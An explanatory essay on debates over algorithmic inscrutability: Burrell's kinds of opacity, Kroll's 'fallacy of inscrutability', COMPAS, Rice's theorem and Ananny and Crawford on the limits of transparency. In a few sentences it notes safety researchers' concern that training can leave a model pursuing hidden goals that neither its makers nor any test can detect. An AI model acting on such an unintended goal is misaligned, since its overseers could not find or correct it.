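# The critique that claims of algorithmic inscrutability are mystification

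## What does it mean to call an algorithm inscrutable?

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output by definite steps. Some algorithms help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial, and others write prose and computer code on request. People who study these systems often call them inscrutable, meaning that nobody can follow how they produce their outputs, even with full access to them. Some scholars of law, computing and society distrust the word because they think calling machines unknowable hides the choices of the people who built them and lets those people avoid responsibility. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, answer that the ignorance is real and that the builders share it.

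The two camps often have different programs in mind, and the difference between those programs is easiest to see in a small case.

### A rule someone wrote and a rule nobody wrote

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a points score. An applicant gets 40 points for two years in the same job, 35 for a year without a missed payment, and 25 for debts below a third of income. The bank lends at 60 points or more. A clerk can check any decision by hand and can also understand the whole rule. Three yes-or-no factors make eight kinds of applicant, and going through them shows that the bank lends exactly when an applicant meets at least two conditions, since the lowest-scoring pair adds up to 60 and no single factor is worth more than 40. The differences between 40, 35 and 25 therefore don't affect any decision, which the bank may not have noticed. A rejected applicant knows what to dispute and can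 ask whoever chose the numbers to explain them.

Now suppose the bank has records of a hundred thousand past loans and turns to machine learning. Its programmers write no rule for lending. They write a procedure that finds a rule in the examples. The program that comes out is a model, and its behaviour depends on learned numbers, called weights, where the points score depended on hand-written rules. In a neural network, the design behind most current AI, the model consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more weight of its own (an offset). If the total is positive the unit passes it on; if not, it passes on zero. For a unit with 20 inputs this comes to

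output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's their weights and b the offset. Every such unit does the same sum. Only the weights differ.

Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The computer runs the model on a past borrower, compares the output (say, an 80% chance of repayment) with what the borrower did, and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would grow if that weight rose a little. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, using the rule "new weight = old weight − step size × slope", and repeats the process with other borrowers many thousands of times. People choose the data, the measure of loss, the number of layers and the step size, but not the individual weights. OpenAI's *Understanding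 neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same distinction for far larger systems, where the company designs the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that emerge.

When a task has no record of right answers to compare with, developers use a reward signal. The model produces an answer or takes an action, a person or another program scores it, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers typically use both methods to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They first train the models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then refine them in "post-training", much of which relies on reward signals. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.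 The safety researchers' worry begins with the fact that a reward signal scores what a model does but does not determine its learned goal, which is what the model ends up pursuing.

### What 12,301 numbers tell a reader

Give the bank a small network. It takes in 20 facts about an applicant, passes them through two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 100 units each, and ends in one output unit that gives the chance of repayment. The weights add up as follows:

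- from the inputs to the first hidden layer: 20 × 100 weights + 100 offsets = 2,100
- from the first hidden layer to the second: 100 × 100 weights + 100 offsets = 10,100
- from the second hidden layer to the output: 100 × 1 weights + 1 offset = 101

That makes 12,301 numbers in all. If the bank printed them in a book of about 250 pages, a rejected applicant could read the whole book and still know next to nothing about the rejection. Suppose entry 7,412 is 0.183, the weight on the connection between a unit in the first hidden layer and a unit in the second. Its effect on an applicant's chances depends on whether the first unit passes on anything for that applicant, on the hundred other numbers that feed into the second unit, and on the weight that carries the second unit's result to the output. The 0.183 can therefore shift the result for one applicant and do nothing for another, whereas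 one could put into words what each number in the points score did.

For any single applicant, some of the network's units output zero and the others do not. Once that pattern is fixed, the network's score is a weighted sum of the 20 inputs, about as readable as the points. But another applicant can produce a different pattern, and with it a different weighted sum. Each unit in the first hidden layer defines one flat boundary in the space of possible applicants, and 100 such boundaries in 20 dimensions can divide that space into roughly 7 × 10²⁰ regions. A trained network may use far fewer, but replacing it would still take a vast number of readable formulas.

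A network with 12,301 weights is tiny, yet even smaller ones can be hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on toy tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. *AlgZoo* reports that the largest network ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. Another, with 432 weights, picks out the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. The researchers could tell what a few of its units compute (one holds, roughly, the largest number so far, leaving out the latest), but they could not explain why the network is right as often as it is. ARC's standard is much stricter than a bank regulator's would be, since an explanation must let one deduce the network's accuracy from its weights,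 without running it on examples and counting the correct answers.

Scale is a further obstacle. Large language models have billions of weights or more, and the individual units in a big network mostly don't stand for anything like "income" or "risk". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the units in its *Interpretability info sheet* to letters of the alphabet, which rarely mean anything alone but do in combination, under spelling rules that nobody knows in advance.

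### Three reasons for being in the dark

A system is opaque to someone who cannot see or follow its workings, whatever the cause. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society at Berkeley, separated three causes in the article *How the Machine "Thinks"*: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the observer's lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between computation in very many dimensions and human reasoning. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas 2018) adopted and refined the list. The causes need different remedies, and disclosure fully addresses only secrecy.

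Calling an algorithm inscrutable can mean that it is secret. If a bank hides its points score, publishing the score solves the problem. Selbst and Barocas distinguish keeping a system's workings secret from keeping its existence secret. Objections to the second go back at least to a 1973 US government report, which said there must be no record-keeping systems on persons "whose very existence is secret". Many consumers still don't know that certain companies score them, often because those companies sell the scores to other businesses and never deal with the consumer. Firms can have defensible reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an investment as a trade secret or preventing applicants from gaming a published rule. Selbst and Barocas point out that all of this can happen without any machine learning.

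Disclosure helps people who lack technical skill only if someone explains what was disclosed. If the bank publishes the points score as computer code, most applicants won't understand it, but a programmer can explain it to them in a few minutes. In Burrell's mismatch, expert help isn't enough, because even when the bank publishes everything, the best experts are left with the book of 12,301 numbers. Selbst and Barocas reserve the word inscrutability for this case, where the rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Their test, taken from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can run the model in their head, or at least work out how changing one input would change the output. Four properties make that harder: effects that are not steady, effects that change direction (more income helps up to a point and then hurts), sudden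 jumps, and a large number of variables. The points score has jumps, including one at exactly two years in a job, but it passes easily because it has only three factors and each can only help.

Being able to run a model in one's head is a modest sort of understanding, because it does not require knowing why the model's rules hold. Selbst and Barocas use the term "nonintuitiveness" for a separate problem, in which people can state a rule but cannot make sense of it.

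Disclosure is still useful when a model is inscrutable in this strict sense, because an outsider who has the weights can test the model as often as they like. They can change an applicant's postcode, keep the other 19 facts the same, and see whether the output changes.

### From credit scores to language models

The public argument of the 2010s was mainly about secrecy. Its best-known book was *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale. The title has two senses. A black box is a recorder, like the one in an aeroplane, and also a device whose inputs and outputs one can observe without knowing how one becomes the other. Pasquale complained that companies were recording people ever more closely while hiding what they did with the records. A bad credit score could cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower would never learn exactly how the company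 had calculated it. An analytics firm could mark a worker down as "unreliable" and never tell her. The argument extended to bail in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had flagged black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that sold COMPAS disputed the analysis and kept the formula secret.

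Pasquale defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", which implies that it can be fixed. On this account, black boxes stay closed because people keep them closed, through locks and passwords, legal duties of silence, or obfuscation, as when a firm answers an investigator's request with 30 million pages. Pasquale knew that openness could backfire, since financiers had responded to disclosure rules by making transactions more complicated. But they had created that complexity for a purpose, and regulators could limit it. Pasquale thought complexity mattered less than secrecy at technology companies.

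Burrell's mismatch fits badly into this picture, because people may be unable to understand a learned model even when nobody intended that. Pasquale addressed this problem on the London School of Economics' Media Policy Project blog (2016), arguing that even if algorithms "transcend all understanding", society can inspect the data that go into them, restrict where firms use them, and demand outputs that do not unfairly burden particular groups.

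Philosophers of science had meanwhile been discussing black boxes too, but they asked whether one may rely on a tool whose workings one cannot follow, not who was to blame. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, traces their discussion back about thirty years to Paul Humphreys, who saw a similarity between neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials. Some of those simulations were also inscrutable in practice, and physicists used them anyway.

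Writers applied the existing vocabulary of inscrutability to language models. Fortune (2025) wrote of their "black box problem" and reported some experts' reply that human minds are often inscrutable too, yet people depend on them daily. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a trained AI as an "inscrutable undocumented system". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI is opaque in a way that ordinary software is not. He explained that a video game character speaks a line because a human programmed it in, whereas nobody can tell at a precise level why a language model chooses one word over another. In September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* still described the leading companies as admitting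 that they do not fully understand their AI.

The same words now described someone else's ignorance. Pasquale wrote about a borrower who knew nothing while the company knew the formula, whereas Amodei writes about the company's own ignorance. Critics of the older debate noticed the overlap, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in VentureBeat against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding how it works inside.

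The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that "no system is wholly inscrutable". He reasons that whoever builds or runs a system has decided that it is fit for some use, and must have had reasons, which others can demand to see. When the people affected by a system cannot understand it, he attributes this to the power its controllers have over them. The mystification critique is the wider argument that calling a system unknowable hides human choices and shields the people who made them. Not all of its proponents go as far as Kroll, and some accept that inscrutability is real.

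The other claim is that training can leave a model pursuing a goal other than the one its makers meant to reward, and that nobody, including its makers, can yet reliably identify that goal from the model's weights.

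## Why does Joshua Kroll call inscrutability a fallacy?

Kroll's 2018 paper criticizes two groups. Legal scholars and social critics called machine learning systems black boxes and concluded that society should keep them away from important decisions. Engineers said that they "cannot" understand what their own systems were doing. Kroll thought both groups saw that nobody could follow a system's machinery and wrongly inferred that nobody understood the system. He argued that people can understand a system well without following its machinery, and that anyone who deploys one must already understand it to some degree, because otherwise they would have no grounds for deploying it.

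### The argument step by step

Kroll spreads the argument over several sections of the paper. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. People build or run every software system for some purpose, and in doing so they make choices and assumptions about how it should behave.
2. Whoever puts a system to use has judged it adequate for that use. This judgement is the fitness determination.
3. They had reasons for the judgement.
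4. Other people can demand those reasons, examine them and attach requirements to them.
5. So somebody always understands the system in terms of what it is for and what it brings about, even if nobody can follow its mechanism. Hence "no system is wholly inscrutable".
6. If the people affected by a system still cannot understand it, the cause is the power that its controllers have over them.

Nobody at the bank that replaced its points score with a network of 12,301 weights can tell a rejected applicant what any one weight contributed to the decision. But somebody approved the change, perhaps because, in a test on 10,000 old loans not used in training, the network would have approved 500 loans that defaulted, compared with 600 for the points score. The applicant's lawyer can ask for that comparison, and can ask whether the old loans included people like her, who chose defaults as the measure,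 and what result would have led the bank to reject the network. The bank can answer these questions without interpreting any of the weights.

The final step claims more than the earlier ones support. If the bank keeps its reasons to itself, its power explains the part of the applicant's ignorance that disclosure would remove, but some ignorance might remain even after full disclosure. Kroll recognizes this gap, and his claim about power depends on his reply to Burrell, who had named complexity as a separate cause of opacity. He argues in a footnote that complexity is a choice too, since the designers of some very complex systems, such as those in aviation, still guarantee how those systems perform.

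He also calls the opposing view a category error, the mistake of asking a question that doesn't apply to the kind of thing being discussed, such as how much the number seven weighs. People who call a computer system inscrutable, he says, treat an instrument as if it held values and had a duty to explain itself, when the values and the duty belong to the people who designed, built and deployed it. He compares the case with human judgement, whose mechanism nobody understands either, though a bank can still review a loan officer's refusals.

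The charge fits some speakers better than others. A spokesman who answers "Who is responsible for these refusals?" with "Nobody knows how the network works" has responded to a question about people with a claim about machinery. An engineer who says nobody can tell which patterns in the data the network relies on isn't ascribing values to anything, and may well be right about the network.

### Knowing a system by its design

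Kroll borrows two terms from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule ("the even numbers between 1 and 9"), while an extensional definition lists the members (2, 4, 6 and 8). Understanding a system intensionally means knowing what its makers wanted it to do, how they went about it, and why they chose that approach over others. Understanding it extensionally means knowing what it does, which people learn by measuring its inputs, outputs and outcomes.

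Engineers produce evidence for intensional understanding as they work. They decide what the system must achieve, turn that into requirements, write design documents for colleagues to review, and test the product. NASA's software handbook describes a table that links each requirement to the parts of the design that meet it and the tests that check it. Because the links run in both directions, a reviewer can spot an untested requirement or a piece of software that no requirement calls for.

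Kroll is especially interested in the alternatives that designers considered and dropped. He would ask who set the requirements, which other designs were possible, why the developer rejected them, and whether all the designs led to a bad outcome or only some. Suppose the bank refuses far more people in one district with its network than it did with the points score. If the bank had also tried a third model that predicted repayment equally well without this effect, the harm followed from a choice, and the file should show who made it. If every model had this effect, the problem may be in the records of past loans.

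Tests are also part of this evidence, since they record what their writers expected of the software. Some programmers write the tests first and use them as the specification. In safety-critical fields, developers also prepare assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. Kroll wants demands for transparency to cover this whole record, because people who see only the code learn little about its purpose.

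He admits that many developers keep no such record. He partly blames the widely used agile methods, in which teams deliver working software in quick rounds and revise it as they go, with little incentive to think hard about consequences. He insists that every system has reasons behind it, at least informal ones. But an informal reason may have been known only to an employee who has since left.

In Kroll's credit example, a model could learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, because clothes go with income. But nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant who heard about the rule could borrow a suit. Reviewers should therefore reject the model even if the correlation is strong, but to do so they must know that it uses clothing. They can easily see this if clothing is a column in the table of inputs. If the bank feeds the network video interviews, however, there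 is no such column, and clothing won't appear in the design documents because no designer chose it. Someone would have to suspect that the network uses clothing and then test for it, for instance by showing it the same applicant in two outfits.

### Knowing a system by what it does

Outsiders usually depend on measurement, since controllers keep the design record private. Insiders need it too, because conditions can change after the data are collected (loans made in a boom are a poor guide to a recession). A measure may also fail to capture what it is meant to represent, as when a lender takes missed payments as a sign of dishonesty.

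Kroll uses advertising systems as an example of technology whose owners know it mainly by its results. It is hard to say why a certain person saw a certain advert at a certain moment, but companies spend heavily on these systems because they can see that people click and that the money comes in. Kroll calls the missing explanation "merely a design choice", though he offers no evidence that designers could have supplied it at an acceptable cost. The example supports his claim that controllers have reasons, but it also shows that those reasons serve the company's purposes. A company can learn from click-through rates that its system makes money, but someone who keeps seeing gambling adverts can't learn why from those rates.

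For measurement from outside he turns to ProPublica's audit of COMPAS. The journalists did not have the formula, and found the gap between black and white defendants by comparing scores with later arrests. Kroll adds that this gap follows from arithmetic, given that arrest rates differed by race and that the designers required a score to mean the same risk for everybody. Invented numbers for two groups of defendants show how that can happen:

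| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scored high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk and re-arrested (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Scored low-risk | 500 | 700 |
| Low-risk and re-arrested (30%) | 150 | 210 |
| Never re-arrested | 550 | 610 |
| Never re-arrested, yet scored high-risk | 200 (36%) | 120 (20%) |

A high score means a 60% chance of re-arrest in either group, as the designers wanted. But among people who were never re-arrested, those in group A had received a high score almost twice as often as those in the other group. When the groups' re-arrest rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can mean the same thing in both groups and also have equal rates of both kinds of mistake (wrongly high and wrongly low).

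Kroll does not think the arithmetic excuses the result. Defendants with wrongly high scores have to post bail when they shouldn't and then find it harder to mount a defence, so a seemingly technical design decision is also an ethical one. The case is good evidence for his argument because nobody needed the formula to find or explain the gap. The journalists proved from outcomes alone that it existed, and the explanation was what the designers intended a score to mean.

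An explanation of one defendant's score could not have exposed the pattern, which is part of why Kroll opposes relying on an individual right to explanation. He also notes that a system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and that people tend to trust answers from machines. Even after a good audit, he says, the system stays as opaque as before to the people it affects if the authorities who hold the data never act on its findings.

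### What he concedes, and Rice's theorem

Kroll concedes that learning methods are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism, and that developers too often apply them to data without asking what the results should capture. The people who control a system may then need experiments or new data to understand it. He still calls this barrier illusory because somebody chose to build the system that way, perhaps out of laziness.

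He had made the point more gently the year before. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) granted that a decision rule can emerge from data in ways that no human can explain. They added in a footnote that deploying such a system when an interpretable one could be used instead is "itself a decision about the system's design".

He also concedes that mathematics limits what anyone can find out by analysing software. The main result is Rice's theorem, from 1953. If a yes-or-no question about what programs do has different answers for different programs, no single method can answer it correctly for every program.

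In the 1930s, Alan Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "denied". To find out whether some program P stops, one could write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and then prints "denied". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so the checker would do what Turing proved impossible. No such checker can exist, and the same argument works for other kinds of behaviour.

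Kroll answers that designers can get around the limit. Rice ruled out a method that works on every program, but a regulator needs assurance only about the program under review, and its designers can write it to make that assurance easy to get. *Accountable Algorithms* uses the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that arose because a program could read parts of the computer's memory it should not have had access to. No tool can find every error of this kind in arbitrary software, but some programming languages make the error impossible, so nobody has to search for it in programs written in them.

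The theorem has little bearing on learned models, but that affects Kroll's case less than one might expect. The bank's network always stops, because it does the same fixed amount of arithmetic for every applicant. In principle, trying every possible applicant would answer any question about its outputs. But if each of the 20 facts could take just ten values, there would be 10²⁰ applicants, and a computer scoring a billion of them every second would need over 3,000 years. Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that no amount of testing can make an observer certain what a program would do in an untried case, even one that differs very slightly from a tested one. Designers can build some guarantees into a network, for instance that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, but they have to be able to state the property first.

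### Pollution or malpractice

Some legal scholars compare the harm from automated decisions to pollution, a by-product that nobody intended or could have foreseen in detail. The comparison leads them towards liability rules based on how much effort a firm made. Kroll objects that arguing a system's effects are unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". He also doubts that the effects are so hard to foresee. Fake news on social networks may have surprised the programmers, but activists or scholars of journalism might have predicted it, and the companies could have consulted them. He does keep the impact assessment from the pollution analogy, because it makes designers ask affected people about a system before they finish it.

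Kroll draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed barriers to accountability in computing in 1996. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, Nissenbaum observed that responsibility gets lost among the many people who work on a system, that people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and that developers refuse to answer for their products. Kroll thinks software defects are a choice, though most people inside and outside the software industry consider them inevitable.

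Kroll would call it malpractice when a controller applies inadequate technology or fails to make a system's results reproducible where they ought to be. Controllers, like doctors, can't foresee every outcome, but the law still punishes doctors who fall below a standard of care. A mistake counts as malpractice only if more responsible behaviour could have prevented the bad outcome.

This is hard to reconcile with his rejection of rules about effort, because malpractice is itself a rule about conduct. A surgeon who does everything a competent surgeon would do has not committed malpractice, even if the patient dies. Kroll could say that the standard should also cover the decision to use a technology at all, so that a firm could not defend itself by showing that it had worked carefully on a system it should never have deployed. Somebody would still have to write that standard, and he admits that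 what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour is "almost entirely unexplored". In 2017 he and his co-authors declined to advocate any liability regime.

### Judged fit and actually fit

A controller can wrongly judge a system to be fit. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gathered 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology sold as AI or as data-driven had caused harm by failing. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority continued its face recognition programme even after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Some tasks are impossible from the start. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's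 face, "with no racial bias", although there is no plausible link between the two.

Officials in Michigan and New York had presumably judged the system fit for use, but it would be odd to say that they understood it.

Kroll can answer that MIDAS was malpractice, since by malpractice he means an unsound determination. This works well for MIDAS, because the agency could have checked accusations before acting on them. But it turns a factual claim, that somebody understands every deployed system, into a demand that somebody ought to. MIDAS counts against the factual claim, while no failure can count against the demand. Kroll conflates the two when he writes that systems "can and must be understood".

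The meaning of "understood" also shifts, and Kroll's borrowing from logic makes the shift easy to miss. In logic, the rule for a collection determines its members, so anyone given the rule "even numbers between 1 and 9" can list them. A design goal determines much less. A vast number of possible networks fit the goal "predict repayment", and they may agree about most applicants but disagree about the one who is complaining. Engineers who write a program by hand can refine the goal until each piece of code corresponds to a requirement, and a table like NASA's records the links. With a learned model, the links go no further than the training procedure. People can give reasons for the choices they made there, but nobody chose individual entries such as number 7,412.

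Kroll's conclusion amounts to the claim that somebody knows what the system is for and how it did on the cases they measured. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when nobody can follow its rules. Both can be true of the bank's network at once. Kroll's advice that lawmakers should never accept a system as necessarily inscrutable therefore needs a further premise, that knowing a system's purpose and measured results is enough to govern it. In a philosophers' dispute over AI in science, Koskinen denies something close to this premise, arguing that nobody can take responsibility for the workings of an application when those workings remain unknown. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that people can, and that Koskinen overlooks how similar human and machine opacity are.

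The premise is plausible for lending, because the use is narrow and the bank finds out within a few years who repaid. It is harder to defend for general-purpose AI, because a company that releases a chatbot has to judge it fit for uses it cannot list. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described technical difficulties in designing representative tests for such systems, and warned that some faults may appear only in real use. Safety researchers would add that a model may have acquired goals in training that no test reveals.

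Kroll can still consistently say that a controller who cannot justify judging a system fit for use should not deploy it. This is probably his strongest position, but it puts him close to the critics he set out to correct, who wanted opaque systems kept out of important decisions. His reason for excluding a system would be that nobody has validated it, rather than that nobody can follow it.

### Replies, and the turn to records

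The earliest published reply concerned *Accountable Algorithms*, which mainly proposed "procedural regularity", the assurance that an authority fixed its rules in advance and applied the same rules to everyone. An authority can prove this without publishing the rules. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the authority cannot later alter unnoticed. After each decision, it can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a checker that the decision came from the sealed rules without disclosing anything else about them. The paper's worked example was the US diversity visa lottery. Kroll and colleagues said that such a proof does not make the rules good policy.

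Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code. Kroll seems to have accepted this argument. His 2018 paper cites Kim's essay and treats measuring outcomes as equal in importance to studying design.

*Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) cites an article by Kroll and the law professor Deven Desai as an example of work that focuses on whether a system functioned correctly and neglects whether its rules are legitimate. This criticism is only partly fair to Kroll's 2018 paper, in which he asks who set the requirements and calls the choice among conflicting values political. But he offers no method for making that choice, and he usually judges a system by whether it meets the goals its makers gave it.

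Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, build on Kroll's idea of explaining an algorithm by its purpose and try to supply what it lacks. They want controllers to publish the goal and why it is worth pursuing, how they turned it into something a computer can measure, how well the system performs and on what data, and proof that they apply the same rule to everyone. For example, a stadium might use face recognition to keep terrorists out. If the vendor trained the system only to get as many faces right as possible, the vendor has treated admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. Once the vendor has to state this, security experts can object to it. Loi and colleagues accept that the justification may be open to dispute, and they want it published so that people can dispute it.

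Kroll's later work also turned to record-keeping. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021) he argued that accountability requires showing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. He identified what AI principles and policy documents from around the world demand of software, and found gaps between those demands and the tools engineers have. These gaps matter to the 2018 argument because outsiders can examine a controller's reasons only if someone recorded them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the principle to language models, arguing that an investigator should be able to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

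A complete record of reasons can contain bad reasons. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes this point about software engineering, where standards define traceability partly as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing", but nothing in the record settles whether that reason was good enough. A transit authority could fully document a pilot that failed every time, including the name of the official who approved the next stage.

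## Would seeing inside a system be enough to hold its makers to account?

Kroll wanted outsiders to see the reasons behind a system. Campaigners more often demanded to see the system itself, on the theory that people can judge a company once it publishes its code and data. Two works often cited beside Kroll's question this theory. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that looking inside a system does not by itself make anyone answer for it. Selbst and Barocas add that people may be able to read every rule in a model and still not know whether the rules are any good. Both pairs accept that experts with full access to a system can fail to understand it, and neither follows Kroll in calling inscrutability a fallacy.

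### From looking to governing

Mike Ananny, a scholar of communication, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social consequences of AI, criticize a chain of logic that they find behind most calls for transparency, in which "observation produces insights which create the knowledge required to govern". In the example of the bank from earlier sections, the bank publishes its network (observation), and people who study it notice how it treats certain applicants (insight). They learn enough about it to say what is wrong (knowledge), and regulators or the public then make the bank change it (control).

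People who expect transparency to produce accountability assume that the truth about a system is a set of facts inside it, so that each disclosure brings an observer closer to the whole. Ananny and Crawford trace this ideal to the Enlightenment. A Swedish law of 1766 gave publishers a right to see government records, and in the 1790s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". Ananny and Crawford also recall the Lantern Laws of eighteenth-century New York, which used visibility to strengthen existing control over enslaved people by making them carry a lamp if they walked the streets after dark without a white person.

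### Where the chain breaks

Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency. Three concern organisations strong enough to survive exposure or exploit it. Data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness, partly because data is hard to trace back to its source once it has entered the market. An organisation can also hide important information by disclosing everything, a tactic Pasquale had complained of. And professions protect their expertise, which makes openness easy to stage or abuse. Tobacco companies, for example, used public research to keep producing alternative explanations of their products' effects on people.

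Openness can also do harm. The people who ran the Underground Railroad, the network that helped enslaved Americans escape, depended on secrecy. Demands for transparency tend to present a false choice between hiding everything and publishing everything, when there are many options in between. WikiLeaks released a database of Afghan war records, holding some back only when its newspaper partners insisted, while Edward Snowden gave his files on government surveillance to journalists and let them choose what to publish. There is also not much evidence that openness creates trust, and sometimes designers distrust the public. Leonardo da Vinci withheld the details of a submarine because he expected people to kill with it.

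Transparency has two more limits, both to do with the people expected to use it. The ideal assumes that people will act like shoppers, who find the information, understand it and choose accordingly, but a refused loan applicant may have no time to study the bank's model and no other bank to go to. People can also see how a system is built without understanding it. Friedrich Froebel, who invented the kindergarten, gave children objects to build with so that they would learn how patterns arise from parts, and Ananny and Crawford think that people learn about complex systems in a similar way, by interacting with them.

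The remaining limits come from the systems themselves. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not pinpoint the fault despite having complete access to the design and code. Systems also change, so someone who receives the source code, training data and test data has a snapshot of one version, which the company may have replaced before anyone finishes studying it.

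Some of these limits count more against disclosure than others. A regulator who receives too much paper to read can refuse it and demand a searchable file, so that limit applies only to bad disclosure. Letting outsiders run a model as well as read it would go some way towards Froebel's kind of learning. But better disclosure would not have helped Google's engineers, who already had full access. Ananny and Crawford support their list with examples and earlier scholarship, and they don't measure how often disclosure fails. One good counterexample is enough to refute the idea that seeing inside a system is always sufficient, which is their main claim. The examples don't show that seeing inside is seldom useful, and Ananny and Crawford grant that access to code may be necessary.

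### Looking across a system

Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside it. They take a system to include its code and data, the people who build and operate it, the people it affects, and the rules and habits that connect them. Two banks could run identical networks and treat their applicants very differently, so someone looking across the bank's lending system would ask who supplied the loan records, who set the cut-off, whether loan officers may overrule the network and how often they do, and what happens when an applicant complains.

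Selbst and Barocas mention that police in Chicago used a model to predict which 400 people were most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city sought funding on the premise that it would offer those people more social services, but it only put them under surveillance. An inspector could have understood the model perfectly without learning of this change of plan.

Ananny and Crawford's proposal is less developed than their criticism. They call it a sketch, and they turn each of the ten limits into a question without working through a case. If an organisation is immune to shame, for instance, they would ask about the imbalance of power that makes it immune. The wide view can also make it harder to assign responsibility. Nissenbaum warned that responsibility gets lost among the many hands that make a computer system, and an investigator who brings in still more people has to be able to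 say which of them are responsible. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, an article on how public bodies use algorithms, gives a reason to keep looking inside systems as well. It argues that people who can't understand an algorithm can't meaningfully contest its decisions, and that without their complaints nobody gets an early warning when it goes wrong.

Ananny and Crawford differ most clearly from Kroll in writing that a system can be "inscrutable even to its creators" because of the scale and speed of its design. They suggest that accountability might then focus on whether anyone understands the system well enough to use it in a given setting, whether it needs more time in development, or whether anyone should build it at all. Kroll assumes that a controller who deploys a system already understands it in the way that matters, while Ananny and Crawford leave open the possibility that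 the controller does not. If the bank says that nobody can follow its network, Kroll would tell it to give its reasons for lending that way. Ananny and Crawford would also treat the statement as possible evidence that the bank should not have the network.

### Running a model in one's head

Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, and Solon Barocas, an information scientist, judge whether a model is inscrutable by whether a person can run it in their head, a test known as simulatability. The result depends on the model's mathematical properties. A model is linear if equal steps in an input produce equal steps in the output, as when every extra £1,000 of income adds two points to a score. It is monotonic if the output never changes direction as an input rises, and continuous if the output never jumps. Its dimensionality is the number of variables. Nobody can draw a graph with more than three axes,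 and 20 variables can interact in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

A model can be hard to follow in all these ways without any machine learning. Selbst and Barocas cite a credit-scoring system in use around the 1970s, described by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Those there for between six months and a year and five months received 30, and those there for between a year and a half and three years and five months received 27. Applicants had to stay for seven and a half years to get back to 39. Points fell and then rose in uneven steps the longer an applicant stayed, and an applicant could lose nine points overnight. A clerk could still look up the right number, but few people could predict how a change in their circumstances would affect a score that combined several factors like this one.

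Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the source of the test, warns against assuming that simple kinds of model pass it. A decision tree, which sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, can be easy to follow for one applicant but impossible to take in as a whole. A tree with ten questions on each path may contain 1,023 in all. Lipton concludes that a very large tree or long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, still uses the test, simulatability, as one of its criteria and limits the depth of its decision trees for that reason.

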